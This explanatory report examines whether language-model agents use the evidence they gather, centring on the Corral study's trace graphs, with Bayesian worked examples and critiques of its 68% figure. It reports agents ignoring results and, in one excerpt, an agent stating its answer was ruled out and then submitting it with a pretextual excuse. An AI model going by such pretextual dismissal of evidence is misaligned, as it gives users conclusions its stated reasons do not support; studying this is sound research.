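# Do language-model agents use the evidence they gather? Measuring belief updating in agent traces

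## What an agent trace is and what it means to update a belief

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Most of the actions are tool calls, which are requests to search the web, open a file, run code or operate an instrument. People now use agents to repair software, look things up and carry out experiments, and all of these jobs depend heavily on how the agent uses the results. An agent that runs a test and ignores the result has wasted the test. It may also give its user a wrong conclusion that looks better supported than a guess because the agent ran an experiment.

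To measure how often this happens, researchers need a record of what the agent did and a standard for how much a given result should have changed its beliefs. The record is easy to get, but the standard is harder to set because an agent should mostly ignore some results.

### One run, step by step

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a scaffold, or harness, which is the program around the model. The scaffold assembles the prompt, finds the tool calls in the model's text, passes them to the tools, adds each result to the history, and stops the loop when an answer arrives or the run reaches its step limit. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. An observation is what a tool returns. A trace, which some papers call a transcript or a trajectory, is the full record of one run, with the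 written reasoning, tool calls, observations and final answer.

Finding out which metal ions a solution contains is a standard exercise in introductory chemistry. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, made a simulated version of it for agents, as one task in their test framework Corral. The agent can mix the sample with reagents, filter off solids, measure acidity, or hold a little of the sample in a flame and read the colour. Each flame test uses up a millilitre. An invented run on a task of this sort, with a single ion to find, might go like this:

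| Step | Written thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sulfate will narrow down the candidates. | Mix part of the sample with a sulfate solution | White precipitate |
| 2 | Barium, strontium and lead all do this. Barium is the likeliest, about 80%. Its flame should be pale green. | Flame test on fresh sample | Red flame |
| 3 | The flame test gave red. The white precipitate confirms barium. | Submit "barium" | None; the run ends |

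The red flame is evidence against barium. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Flame tests for metal ions* lists pale green for barium and red for strontium, and the agent had predicted green one step earlier. The precipitate doesn't distinguish the two metals, since the agent had said that strontium gives the same one.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed this layout, in which written thoughts alternate with actions. The agent picks each action $a_t$ based on its context $c_t$, which consists of all the observations and actions so far. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$, the actions that the environment offers, to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ is an action in $\mathcal{L}$. It doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, and is only added to the context: $c_{t+1} = (c_t,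 \hat{a}_t)$. It can still matter a good deal, because the model reads its earlier thoughts when it produces the next step.

The format doesn't require the model to write about the observation it has just received. For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought at every step, but for tasks with many actions they let it decide when to write one. In structured tool calling, another common arrangement, the model returns a tool's name and arguments in a form that software can parse, and the trace may contain very little written reasoning.

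### Five places to look for an effect

Evidence uptake means that an observation makes a difference to what the agent later writes, does or answers. Researchers can check on an observation at five points:

1. The observation enters the context, so that the model has it to work with.
2. A later thought mentions it.
3. A later thought interprets it, that is, draws something from it that bears on the question ("red is wrong for barium").
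4. The agent's stated belief changes. This is what the agent writes that it thinks, or the probability it gives when somebody asks.
5. The next action or the final answer changes. From these a researcher can infer an action belief, much as one infers from a bet what the bettor expects.

In this report, "belief" refers to what the agent writes and how it behaves, whether or not a language model has beliefs in the way people do.

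The invented run passes the checks for entry and mention, since the agent mentions the red flame in its last thought. It fails at interpretation because the agent never compares the red flame with the green one it had predicted. Neither its stated belief nor its answer changes.

The agent could also have ended with the thought "red does not fit barium, so strontium is now more likely" and still submitted barium, in which case its stated belief would have changed without changing its answer. Or it could have submitted strontium without mentioning the flame in any thought. A researcher who counts mentions would classify that run as ignoring the evidence, even though the answer fits the evidence. A change of course that is not stated in the trace is a silent revision. Because silent revisions are possible, a trace can miss the middle of the five points and still reach the last.

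Evidence that an agent has gathered may no longer be in the model's input when it is needed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so scaffolds have to shorten the history when it outgrows that limit. The scaffolds used by Ríos-García and colleagues cut earlier messages, other than the model's own, to 100 characters. A long table of measurements from early in a run could then be reduced to its first line by the time it matters. An agent that fails to use the rest of the table has lost the evidence rather than ignored it, and fixing this requires changing the scaffold.

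An agent's actions can also be misleading evidence of uptake. If the agent sees a red flame and then runs a specific test for strontium, it appears to have used the result, but it might have run that test after a green flame too. Checking this requires a second run in which the flame is a different color.

### How far a result should move a belief

So far "changes" has meant any change at all. Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how to learn from evidence, gives the size. The convenient version uses odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

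$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\lnot H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \lnot H)}$$

The new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For a yes-or-no test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

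In the invented run, $H$ is "the ion is barium". Suppose a red flame appears in 5% of tests on barium and 50% of tests on the other candidates (strontium burns red, lead does not). A red flame is then ten times as likely if $H$ is false, so the odds of 4 to 1 should fall by a factor of ten. That gives 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.4/1.4 = 29%. The agent should have gone from being fairly confident that the ion is barium to thinking it probably isn't.

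A flame with no distinct colour also counts against barium, which should give green, but only slightly. According to Creative Chemistry's *Flame tests*, barium's pale flame may be brief and hard to see. If the chance of seeing no distinct colour is 40% for barium and 48% for the others, the result is 1.2 times as likely if the guess is wrong as if it is right. The odds on barium fall from 4 to about 3.3, and the belief from 80% to 77%. An agent can therefore barely react to this result and still submit barium without making a mistake.

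| Flame | Chance if barium | Chance if another ion | Belief in barium afterwards, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5% | 50% | 29% |
| No distinct colour | 40% | 48% | 77% |
| Green | 55% | 2% | 99% |

(If one weights the three beliefs by how often each flame should turn up, they average out at the 80% from which the agent started, as they must for anyone who follows the rule.)

An agent's belief after a test should depend on its earlier belief as well as the result. If earlier tests had already made the agent 99% confident in barium (odds of 99 to 1), the same red flame should have lowered its confidence to 91% (odds of 9.9 to 1), and barium would still have been the right answer to submit. So an unchanged answer does not show that the agent ignored the flame, even when the evidence against the answer is strong. The agent's confidence should have fallen, but a researcher can see this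 only if the agent states a probability or can show doubt in another way, such as by running one more test.

Entrenchment is changing a belief less than the evidence warrants, and overreaction is changing it more. In this example, an agent that stays at 80% after the red flame is entrenched, while one that drops to 29% because it saw no distinct colour has overreacted. Both judgements depend on knowing the likelihoods, which here come from an invented table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods. A researcher who tests agents can do the same by, for instance, drawing balls from an urn of known contents. Nobody has such figures for a failed software test or a disappointing search. In those cases, a researcher can usually tell which way the belief should have moved, and perhaps whether the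 evidence was strong or weak, but can't calculate an exact figure such as 29%.

### Doubting the instrument

An agent may also keep its guess because it judges the result unreliable, and sometimes it is right to do so. In a flame test, for example, the wire loop that holds the sample picks up residue from whatever it touched before, and the intense colour of sodium often masks that of other metals, which is why Creative Chemistry tells pupils to clean the loop properly.

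Suppose the agent dipped the loop in a strontium solution a few steps earlier, and there is an even chance that enough of it remains to turn any flame red. A red flame is now quite likely whatever the sample is. The chance is 52.5% for barium (half of 5% plus half of 100%) and 75% for the other ions (half of 50% plus half of 100%). The ratio between these chances has dropped from 10 to about 1.4, so the belief in barium should fall only from 80% to 74%. The red flame is now mostly evidence about the loop, and it raises the probability of contamination from 50% to 88%.

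The same excuse justifies much less discounting when contamination is unlikely. If the chance of a dirty loop was 1%, the belief in barium should fall to 32%, only slightly above the 29% it would reach with a loop known to be clean. An agent can truthfully write "the loop may be contaminated" in both cases, so telling reasonable discounting from a pretext requires checking the rest of the trace. The reader has to check whether there was a reason to distrust the instrument before the unwelcome result came in, whether that reason accounts for this particular result, and whether the agent did anything about it. Cleaning the loop and repeating the test takes little effort, and a second red flame, from a clean loop, would lower the belief from 74% to 22%.

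Ríos-García and colleagues print an excerpt from a trace in which an agent dismisses evidence for a reason that doesn't apply to it. The agent had to work out the structure of a molecule and had settled on an isopropyl ester. It simulated the spectrum of that ester and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote that the molecule was therefore not an isopropyl ester, but then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the ground that simulations are approximations and can have errors. A simulation can misplace a signal, but the number of hydrogen atoms behind the signal follows from the proposed structure, so a better simulation would still have shown six. The agent mentioned the evidence, interpreted it correctly and stated the right conclusion, but did not change its answer.

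An agent ignores a result if the result plays no part in what follows, and discounts it if the agent weighs it and finds it weak or suspect. Both can lead to the same next action and the same final answer, and they can look identical in a trace with few written thoughts.

### What a final-answer score leaves out

Most tests of agents score the outcome of the run. In Corral's ion task, the environment compares the submitted ions with the true ones and returns a one or a zero. Some tests check the state of the world instead of what the agent says. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Scoring outcomes is a sensible way to find out whether the agent did the job, but it was never meant to show how. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that a correct answer gets the same score whether the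 agent looked it up or reached it by testing hypotheses, and a wrong answer gets the same score whether the agent inquired carefully or made it up.

For a single run, the score can reward the wrong agent. If the sample was barium and a dirty loop turned the flame red, an agent that ignored the flame gets full marks, while an agent that had no reason to suspect the loop and correctly revised its belief by Bayes' rule gets none. Kevin Jablonka, a co-author of the Corral study, told Science News in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that one cannot typically trust a result without also trusting the process that led to it.

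Averaging over many runs removes the luck, but the average score still doesn't reliably show whether an agent used its evidence. If an examiner sets the task a thousand times with clean loops, barium in 80% of the samples and the flame probabilities from the table, an agent that always answers "barium" scores 80%, whether it ignores the flame or never lights it. An agent that follows Bayes' rule changes its answer only after a red flame, and it scores 86% if every red flame that doesn't come from barium comes from strontium. The examiner could just as well attribute the six-point gap to one model knowing a little more chemistry than the other.

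## Labelling the steps of scientific agents' traces: the Corral study

Ríos-García and colleagues built Corral to examine how an agent reaches its answer as well as whether the answer is right. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks, had a language model turn about 620 of the traces into graphs of hypotheses, tests and evidence, and searched the graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning. Their main result is that 68% of the labelled traces contain evidence that the agent collected but never used, meaning that no later written step draws on it.

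### Eight domains, three models, two scaffolds

The tasks come from eight domains.

| Domain | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Molecular simulation | Set up and run simulations of moving atoms to predict a material's properties |
| Adsorption surface construction | Build a model of a catalyst's surface with a molecule attached |
| Property prediction | Gather data and train a machine-learning model to predict how stable materials are |
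| Atomic force microscopy | Operate a real microscope and analyse its images of a surface |
| Circuit inference | Work out a hidden network of resistors from the resistance between pairs of points |
| Retrosynthetic planning | Plan a route to a target molecule from chemicals on sale, within a budget |
| Inorganic qualitative analysis | Identify the metal ions in a solution |
| Spectroscopic structure elucidation | Work out the structure of an unknown compound from its spectra |

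In the first three, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure correctly, while in the last two it has to form hypotheses and rule them out. Planning a synthesis falls in between. Most domains come in several levels of difficulty. The easiest ion task has three to five common ions as candidates, while the hardest has fifteen or more, including some that react similarly.

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Much stronger models have come out since, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of agents. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, with no separate planner and nothing carried over between tasks. An agent had between 20 and 40 model calls to finish a task. An earlier paper on Corral, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice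 in Scientific LLM Agents*, compared the two scaffolds in four of these fields and found that the choice made little difference to success.

Ríos-García and colleagues labelled only ReAct traces, because those contain written thoughts. They picked them to balance domains, models and levels of difficulty. Their appendix puts the number at 626, and Science News reported 619. (Two experts also tagged the steps of 773 traces by hand, with markers such as planning, validation attempts and hallucinations. That was a separate exercise, and the percentages for ignored evidence don't come from it.)

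### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, so one of the three models under study also labelled the traces of all three. It read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and made two passes. In the first pass, it marked the steps, which become the nodes of the graph:

- A hypothesis is a revisable claim about the system or the agent's current best guess at the answer.
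- A test is any action that seeks new scientific information, including looking something up.
- Evidence is what comes back. Every observation gets this label and no other.
- A judgment interprets a result. Merely repeating the result doesn't count.
- A commitment means that the agent has settled on an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support, and won't revise it. The labelling model may infer a commitment from what the agent does, whereas every other label needs explicit text.
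- A final answer is the submission itself.

A further label, "neutral", covers chores such as copying files.

In the second pass, Claude connected the nodes with arrows, or edges. The instructions allowed only these:

| Edge | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| tests | a hypothesis or judgment | the test meant to check it |
| observes | a test | the evidence it produced |
| informs | evidence | a hypothesis, judgment or commitment |
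| informs | a judgment | a hypothesis, commitment or later judgment |
| contradicts | evidence or a judgment | a hypothesis |
| updates to | a hypothesis | the hypothesis that replaces it |
| competes with | a hypothesis | a rival that the agent considers at the same time |

Claude had to support every node and edge with a quotation from the trace and leave out anything it was unsure of. A program then deleted any edge whose type was not on the list.

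In the invented barium run, "The ion is barium" is a hypothesis, and a "tests" edge connects it to the flame test. An "observes" edge connects the flame test to the red flame. The agent's remark that the flame test gave red only repeats the observation, so it isn't a judgment, and no edge leads on from the red flame. If the agent had written "red does not fit barium", that would have been a judgment, informed by the flame and contradicting the hypothesis.

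No permitted edge runs directly from evidence to a test or a final answer. If an agent sees the red flame, writes nothing about it and moves on to a specific test for strontium, its graph has the same gap as that of an agent that never took in the result.

Two experts revised the labelling instructions, using a set of 50 traces, until they were satisfied with the output. Three experts then checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with Claude's labels on 95.7% of the items and with one another on 92.6%. They marked existing labels right or wrong, which is easier to agree on than labelling a trace from scratch.

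### Six patterns in the graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues defined each pattern of reasoning as a template, a small arrangement of nodes and edges that a program can search for. They based some templates on ideas from the philosophy and methodology of science, such as Karl Popper's view that a scientist should try to refute a hypothesis, and others on failures they noticed while reading traces.

**Evidence non-uptake** occurs when a piece of evidence has no edge leading to a later judgment, hypothesis or commitment. In the published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It requested a list of structures with that formula and received 20, including the correct one. It then ran another calculation and began simulating the spectra of structures one at a time. The researchers read this as guessing without consulting the list, although the agent wrote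 that it would look back at the list and focus on the candidates with methyl ester groups.

An **untested claim** is a hypothesis that the agent never tests. In one run, the agent looked at a spectrum and concluded that the molecule contained an acetyl group and two linked CH₂ groups. It then measured the molecule's mass without designing a test for those groups. The spectrum was evidence for the acetyl group, although Science News described this pattern as making claims without any supporting evidence.

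A **contradiction without repair** is a hypothesis that some evidence or judgment contradicts and that the agent neither updates nor sets against an alternative.

A **fixed belief trace** has no "updates to" edge. In the published example, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and mistook a directory called "SW" for the file it needed. After several other errors, the simulation stopped with a lost-atoms error, and the agent blamed the heating rate. The graph contains six hypotheses and no updates. But by the time of the lost-atoms error, the script pointed to a file inside the directory, so this is partly a case of silent revision, which the template can't detect.

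The other two templates describe good practice. In **refutation-driven belief revision**, evidence leads the agent to replace one hypothesis with another. An agent in the barium example that wrote "strontium is now more likely" would fit this template even if it then submitted barium, because the template covers only the stated belief. In **convergent multi-test evidence**, the agent checks one hypothesis with several independent tests.

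### How common the patterns were

A trace counts as showing a pattern if the pattern occurs in it at least once. Evidence non-uptake appeared in 68% of traces, untested claims in 53%, refutation-driven revision in 26%, and convergent tests in 7%. 71% of traces had no belief update. The 68% is a share of traces rather than observations, so a trace in which the agent failed to use one of twenty results counts the same as one in which it used none of them.

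Non-uptake was common in all kinds of task. The shares for the three groups of domains (carrying out workflows, strategic reasoning and hypothesis-driven inquiry) were, from highest to lowest, 82%, 66% and 60%. Harder versions of the tasks didn't change the patterns in any consistent direction. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in much the same way whether they are following a set procedure or solving a problem.

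The models differed a good deal more:

| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Fixed belief trace | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Refutation-driven belief revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Convergent multi-test evidence | 13% | 2% | 6% |
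| Hypothesis formed from evidence | 63% | 78% | 51% |
| New test prompted by a judgment | 47% | 62% | 16% |

(The running text of the appendix has different figures, such as 88% non-uptake for both Claude and GPT-4o and revision in only 4% and 1% of their traces. It mentions just two labelled models, so it probably dates from an earlier round of the analysis. The table fits the headline percentages.)

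Claude had the highest rates of both non-uptake and revision. Both can be high because a long run can contain an unused result at one point and a proper change of mind at another. Claude also tended to make more tool calls than the other two models, and an agent that collects more observations has more chances to leave one unused.

Ranking the three models by non-uptake alone, as in the first row, would put them in nearly the wrong order. GPT-OSS has the lowest rate, but it revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in just 13% of traces and left claims untested in 72%. It also produced malformed output, such as tool calls that the software couldn't read, in 41%. Its graphs contain less of nearly everything, good and bad, which suggests that its non-uptake rate is low partly because less happened in its runs.

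The last two rows show that the agents used evidence for some purposes. In more than half of each model's traces, the agent looked at data first and formed a hypothesis from it. Claude and GPT-4o also often chose their next test based on how they interpreted a result. It was less common for the agents to drop a hypothesis once they had one. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a co-author, told Science News that even when the evidence is clear, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That is too strong as a general statement, since Claude changed a hypothesis in response to evidence in two traces out of five. The 26% is also a share of all traces, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and the agent found no evidence to refute it.

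### The isopropyl ester, message by message

The agent that submitted an isopropyl ester after ruling it out was Claude Sonnet 4.5, on one of the harder spectroscopy tasks. It had a proton spectrum of an unknown compound. Each signal in a proton spectrum comes from a set of hydrogen atoms. The signal's position, in parts per million (ppm), depends on the atoms' surroundings, and its area shows how many hydrogens produce it. The agent's candidate was the isopropyl ester of 2-(dimethylamino)benzoic acid. An isopropyl group is a CH carrying two methyl (CH₃) groups, whose six hydrogens are equivalent.

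| Message | What happened | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The simulated spectrum of the candidate arrived. It had a signal at 1.46 ppm from six hydrogens, where the measured spectrum had one at 1.43 ppm from three. | Evidence |
| 18 | The agent noted the difference and wrote that the compound was not an isopropyl ester. It then called a tool that computes molecular formulas. | Judgment, informed by the evidence and contradicting the hypothesis |
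| 20 | The agent wrote that simulations are approximations, listed four points in favour of the isopropyl ester, and submitted it. | Judgment, commitment, final answer |

No edge led from the red flame in the invented run, but here one edge leads from the evidence to a judgment and another from the judgment to the hypothesis. The observation therefore doesn't match the template for evidence non-uptake. It fits the template for contradiction without repair, because no "updates to" edge follows and the agent proposes no alternative.

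Three of the four points in the agent's last message are also weak evidence. The agent cited a four-line signal at 5.05 ppm, a six-hydrogen signal that matches the dimethylamino group, four hydrogens on the benzene ring, and a carbonyl carbon at 168.30 ppm. The last three would appear in any ester of the same acid, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The remaining point counts against the agent's answer. A hydrogen with $n$ equivalent hydrogens on neighbouring atoms normally gives a signal of $n+1$ lines. The lone hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six such neighbours and should give seven lines. Four lines mean three neighbours, so the CH is attached to one methyl group. The agent wrote at message 18 that the data showed one methyl group on the CH, not two, but two messages later it listed the same signal as key evidence for the isopropyl ester.

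This entrenchment is unusual because the agent made the correct revision and then undid it. The example is a single published excerpt, which the researchers chose because it illustrates the pattern well. Contradictions that the agent never repaired appeared in about a quarter of the traces from Claude and GPT-4o.

### What the researchers conclude

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that an agent may reach a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence and leaving its hypotheses untested, and that its reliability on new problems is then unknown. They attribute these patterns more to the underlying models than to the scaffolds, and expect the patterns to persist until developers train models on the quality of their reasoning. Until then, they write, the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it".

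That conclusion is hard to dispute for the isopropyl ester, because the agent's stated reasons wouldn't support its answer even if the answer had been right. It is less secure for the 68% as a whole. An agent might identify an ion with two decisive tests and never comment on a routine acidity reading. Its trace would count as non-uptake, but the two tests would still justify its answer. Someone who checks an agent's answer independently can also be justified in believing it, however the agent reached it. The argument matters most where no such check is available, as in research on questions nobody has answered yet.

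### Later work with graphs and known causes

The study appeared as a preprint in April 2026. The project's website, LamaLab's *Corral*, cites it as a preprint and lets readers browse the labelled traces. Researchers who responded to the study in November still cited it as a preprint too. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who was not involved, told Science News that the study goes "a little bit beyond the classical idea of benchmark" because it examines the process.

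*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to newer models. It also used a language model to turn traces into graphs, but instead of flagging a trace in which something went wrong once, it measured how often agents gave a certain response when one was called for. For instance, after every experiment, the agent should read the result and say what it shows. In 91 runs in which agents had ten hours to train a small language model, they launched 6,115 experiments and reached a verdict that they didn't later withdraw on 37% of them. The share was 24% in runs on chip design and 85% in attempts to break a training-speed record.

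Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent repaired a contradicted idea or explained why it had failed. In the language-model training runs, GPT-5.6 did so 43% of the time and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, 67%. These rates are more informative than Corral's 26% because they exclude runs in which no evidence contradicted the agent's ideas. But they come from only twelve runs for GPT-5.6 and six for GLM-5.2, and like Corral's they depend on what the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 had too few recorded contradictions to get a score. Shi and colleagues point out that when a record omits a model's reasoning, their method can't distinguish reasoning the model didn't write down from reasoning that never happened.

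The preprint that responds most directly to Corral is *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, by Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026). They agree that audits like Corral's show symptoms of a real problem, but object that "without ground truth they cannot locate its source". Corral's tasks do have known answers, but its graphs don't show which experiments could have distinguished the right answer from its rivals, or whether the agent ran them.

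To find that out, Gogleva and colleagues generated artificial organisms, each a network of 20 invented genes with one hidden fault. An agent could turn genes up or down and measure three traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a way to restore the traits to their healthy range. The researchers knew each network completely, so they could simulate every possible fault under every possible experiment. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, for a total of 420 sessions.

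In organisms where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing this evidence, so it had not come too late to use. In one session, three experiments in a row favoured the true fault over a gene called G008, and the agent still blamed G008 fourteen experiments later, though its treatment worked. On one set of 20 organisms, Claude Opus 4.6 cured all of them but correctly diagnosed 55%, so it would have received a perfect score if only cures had counted.

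Gogleva and colleagues then took records of real sessions and gave the models varying amounts of help in reading them. When they assigned a model the wrong hypothesis and showed it a single decisive result, along with the outcome that each candidate fault predicted, it switched hypotheses at least 94% of the time. When models had the whole record and the predictions, they picked the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the researchers withheld the predictions and gave only the two candidate faults. The models could find the decisive result and switch hypotheses, but they had trouble working out what each hypothesis implied, which they needed to interpret the result.

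If the same is true of Corral's agents, they left some of the evidence in their graphs unused because they didn't know how to interpret it, and telling them to take contrary results more seriously would do little good. But this can't explain every case. The agent with the isopropyl ester had a simulator to work out the prediction, and it failed only after it had interpreted the mismatch correctly and said what it meant.

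The same probes also showed the opposite error, in which models drew conclusions from uninformative results. When the two faults predicted outcomes too close to tell apart given the measurement noise, the right response was that the result didn't favor either fault. The models gave that response only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise they usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. In the version where they started with a hypothesis, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model.

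## What the figure of 68% ignored evidence does and does not measure

In 68% of the labelled Corral traces, at least one observation has no recorded link to anything the agent wrote later. Science News accurately reported that agents had ignored evidence "at least once" in 68% of tasks. The figure does not show that agents ignore most of their evidence, or that they ignore it 68% of the time. Calculating how often agents ignore evidence would require knowing how many results each trace contains and how many of them called for a response.

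### Longer traces are easier to flag

Suppose an agent leaves each observation unused with probability $q$, independently of the others. A trace with $n$ observations then contains at least one unused observation with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If an agent leaves each observation unused with probability $q$ = 5%, the template for evidence non-uptake flags 40% of traces with ten observations and 87% of traces with forty, even though the agent is equally careful in both cases. If every Corral trace had ten observations, a figure of 68% would mean that agents left about 11% of their observations unused. In real runs the unused observations probably cluster, because an agent that has lost its way may ignore several in a row. Clustering weakens the effect of trace length but doesn't remove it.

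A count per trace is still the right one for some purposes. If a single neglected result could overturn a conclusion, a user wants to know whether the run contains any. But it is a poor way to compare models that do different amounts of work, and this matters for Corral's oddest result, which is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the most tasks and also had the most non-uptake. Claude also made the most tool calls. The observation counts in this table are invented, but they show what could follow:

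| Model | Traces flagged in Corral | Observations per trace (invented) | Share of observations unused, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 20 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 5 | 8% |

Claude's traces would need nearly four times as many observations as GPT-OSS's for length alone to explain the gap between the two models. That could be the case, because the labelled traces all come from the ReAct scaffold, in which GPT-OSS could barely work. It solved none of the tasks on building catalyst surfaces with ReAct, but all of them with structured tool calling. The same change raised its success rate on property prediction from 0% to 80%. Many of its labelled runs probably failed before producing much evidence that the model could ignore.

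A separate set of Claude and GPT-4o traces, which experts tagged by hand, also suggests that trace length matters. One tag marks a step where the agent repeats tool calls without taking in new information. In ReAct traces, this tag makes up 8% of Claude's tags and 15% of GPT-4o's. This share is closer to a rate per step, and Claude, the stronger model, does better on it. Trace length therefore probably explains much of Claude's poor ranking, but confirming this would require a count of used and unused observations for each model.

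### File listings count as evidence

Corral labels every observation as evidence, even the result of a "neutral" chore. A message confirming that a file exists or an error about a misplaced bracket therefore has the same status in the graph as a red flame.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influence the run. Most routine tool outputs can affect what an agent does next without justifying any claim. For example, an agent that reads "file written" and moves on to the next step has made full use of the message. Corral's graphs can't record this kind of use because they have no edge from evidence to the next action.

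Workflow tasks produce many of these outputs because the agent spends its time converting files, writing scripts and launching programs. These tasks had the highest non-uptake rate of the three groups, 82%, yet agents did very well on some of them, and Claude solved every catalyst-surface task. In the hypothesis-driven group, non-uptake was only 60%, but GPT-4o with ReAct never solved more than 6% of the tasks at any level of difficulty. If non-uptake were mostly harmful neglect, we would expect agents to do worse on the tasks with more of it.

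Corral's tables put a rough limit on how many of the flagged traces housekeeping can explain. Only a test can have an "observes" edge to its result, so the unused output of a neutral action has no edges. Ríos-García and colleagues' template for evidence without edges fits 30% of Claude's traces, 20% of GPT-4o's and 2% of GPT-OSS's, so outputs of neutral actions can't account for most of the flagged traces. But Claude, as the labelling model, sometimes labelled housekeeping as a test, as it did with a directory listing in the published silicon example. The template would not match routine outputs of that sort, and nobody has counted them.

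### Links that the labelling could miss

Claude read each trace in windows of 20 messages, each starting 15 messages after the last, so neighbouring windows shared five messages. In a ReAct trace, the agent's messages alternate with observations. If the agent uses a result in its next message, the two always fall in the same window. They share a window 73% of the time if the agent uses the result five steps later, 33% of the time if it does so eight steps later, and never beyond ten steps. Claude also had a list of the nodes when it drew the edges, which may have let it link some messages that never shared a window, but it could not read those messages side by side.

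In this kind of work, agents often use evidence long after they gather it. An agent may collect several spectra, spend a dozen steps on candidate structures and cite the spectra only when it submits its answer. Runs could last up to 40 model calls, so this problem affects long traces more than short ones.

Claude was instructed to leave out any edge it was unsure of, which is sensible for avoiding false edges but makes the agents look worse on two measures. Evidence non-uptake is defined by a missing edge, so each cautious omission could add a case of ignored evidence. Refutation-driven revision is counted only when edges are present, so omitting them makes it appear rarer.

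Ríos-García and colleagues' published example of non-uptake shows how hard these judgements are. Right after receiving its list of 20 structures, the agent wrote that it could see several candidates there, and two messages later it wrote that it was "looking back at the isomers list". If we go by the words alone, the agent used the list. The labelled graph has no node for the first of these messages, although the instructions required at least one for every agent message.

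The chemistry supports the researchers, however. The agent went on to simulate methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, whose formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it can't have been on a list of C₁₈H₁₄O₂ structures. The agent said that it was choosing from the list and then chose something else. The verdict of non-uptake is close to right, but the graph doesn't contain the reason. Claude had instructions not to use outside knowledge, and a labeller who followed the text faithfully would have recorded a link and missed the failure. (The report's later discussion of faithfulness takes up the wider problem of agents whose words and actions differ.)

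### What the 26% is a share of

Science News wrote that the agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time". The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had nothing to revise, so it is not the success rate when agents met contradictory evidence, as the wording suggests.

The table of patterns allows a rough correction. Take only the traces that contain either a refutation-driven revision or a contradiction without repair:

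| Model | Revision, share of all traces | Contradiction without repair, share of all traces | Revision, share of traces with either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% | at least 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% | at least 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 8% | at least 62% |

The last column gives minimums because some traces contain both patterns, which would make the combined group smaller. By this count, agents that registered a contradiction revised a hypothesis at least about half the time, well above 26%.

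This correction also has a serious weakness, because it covers only contradictions that appear in the graph. When an agent sees a red flame and never remarks that red is wrong for barium, the trace may contain no recorded contradiction, so the calculation can miss the agent's worst failures. It also leaves out contradictions that an agent handled by weighing a rival hypothesis. Claude's true success rate could be well below 64%, and Corral's labels can't be used to determine how far below. They also don't justify treating the 26% as a success rate.

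### What the experts agreed on

The three experts who marked Claude's labels correct or incorrect agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. Yet their average score on Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, was 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each expert assigned the same number of "correct" marks at random.

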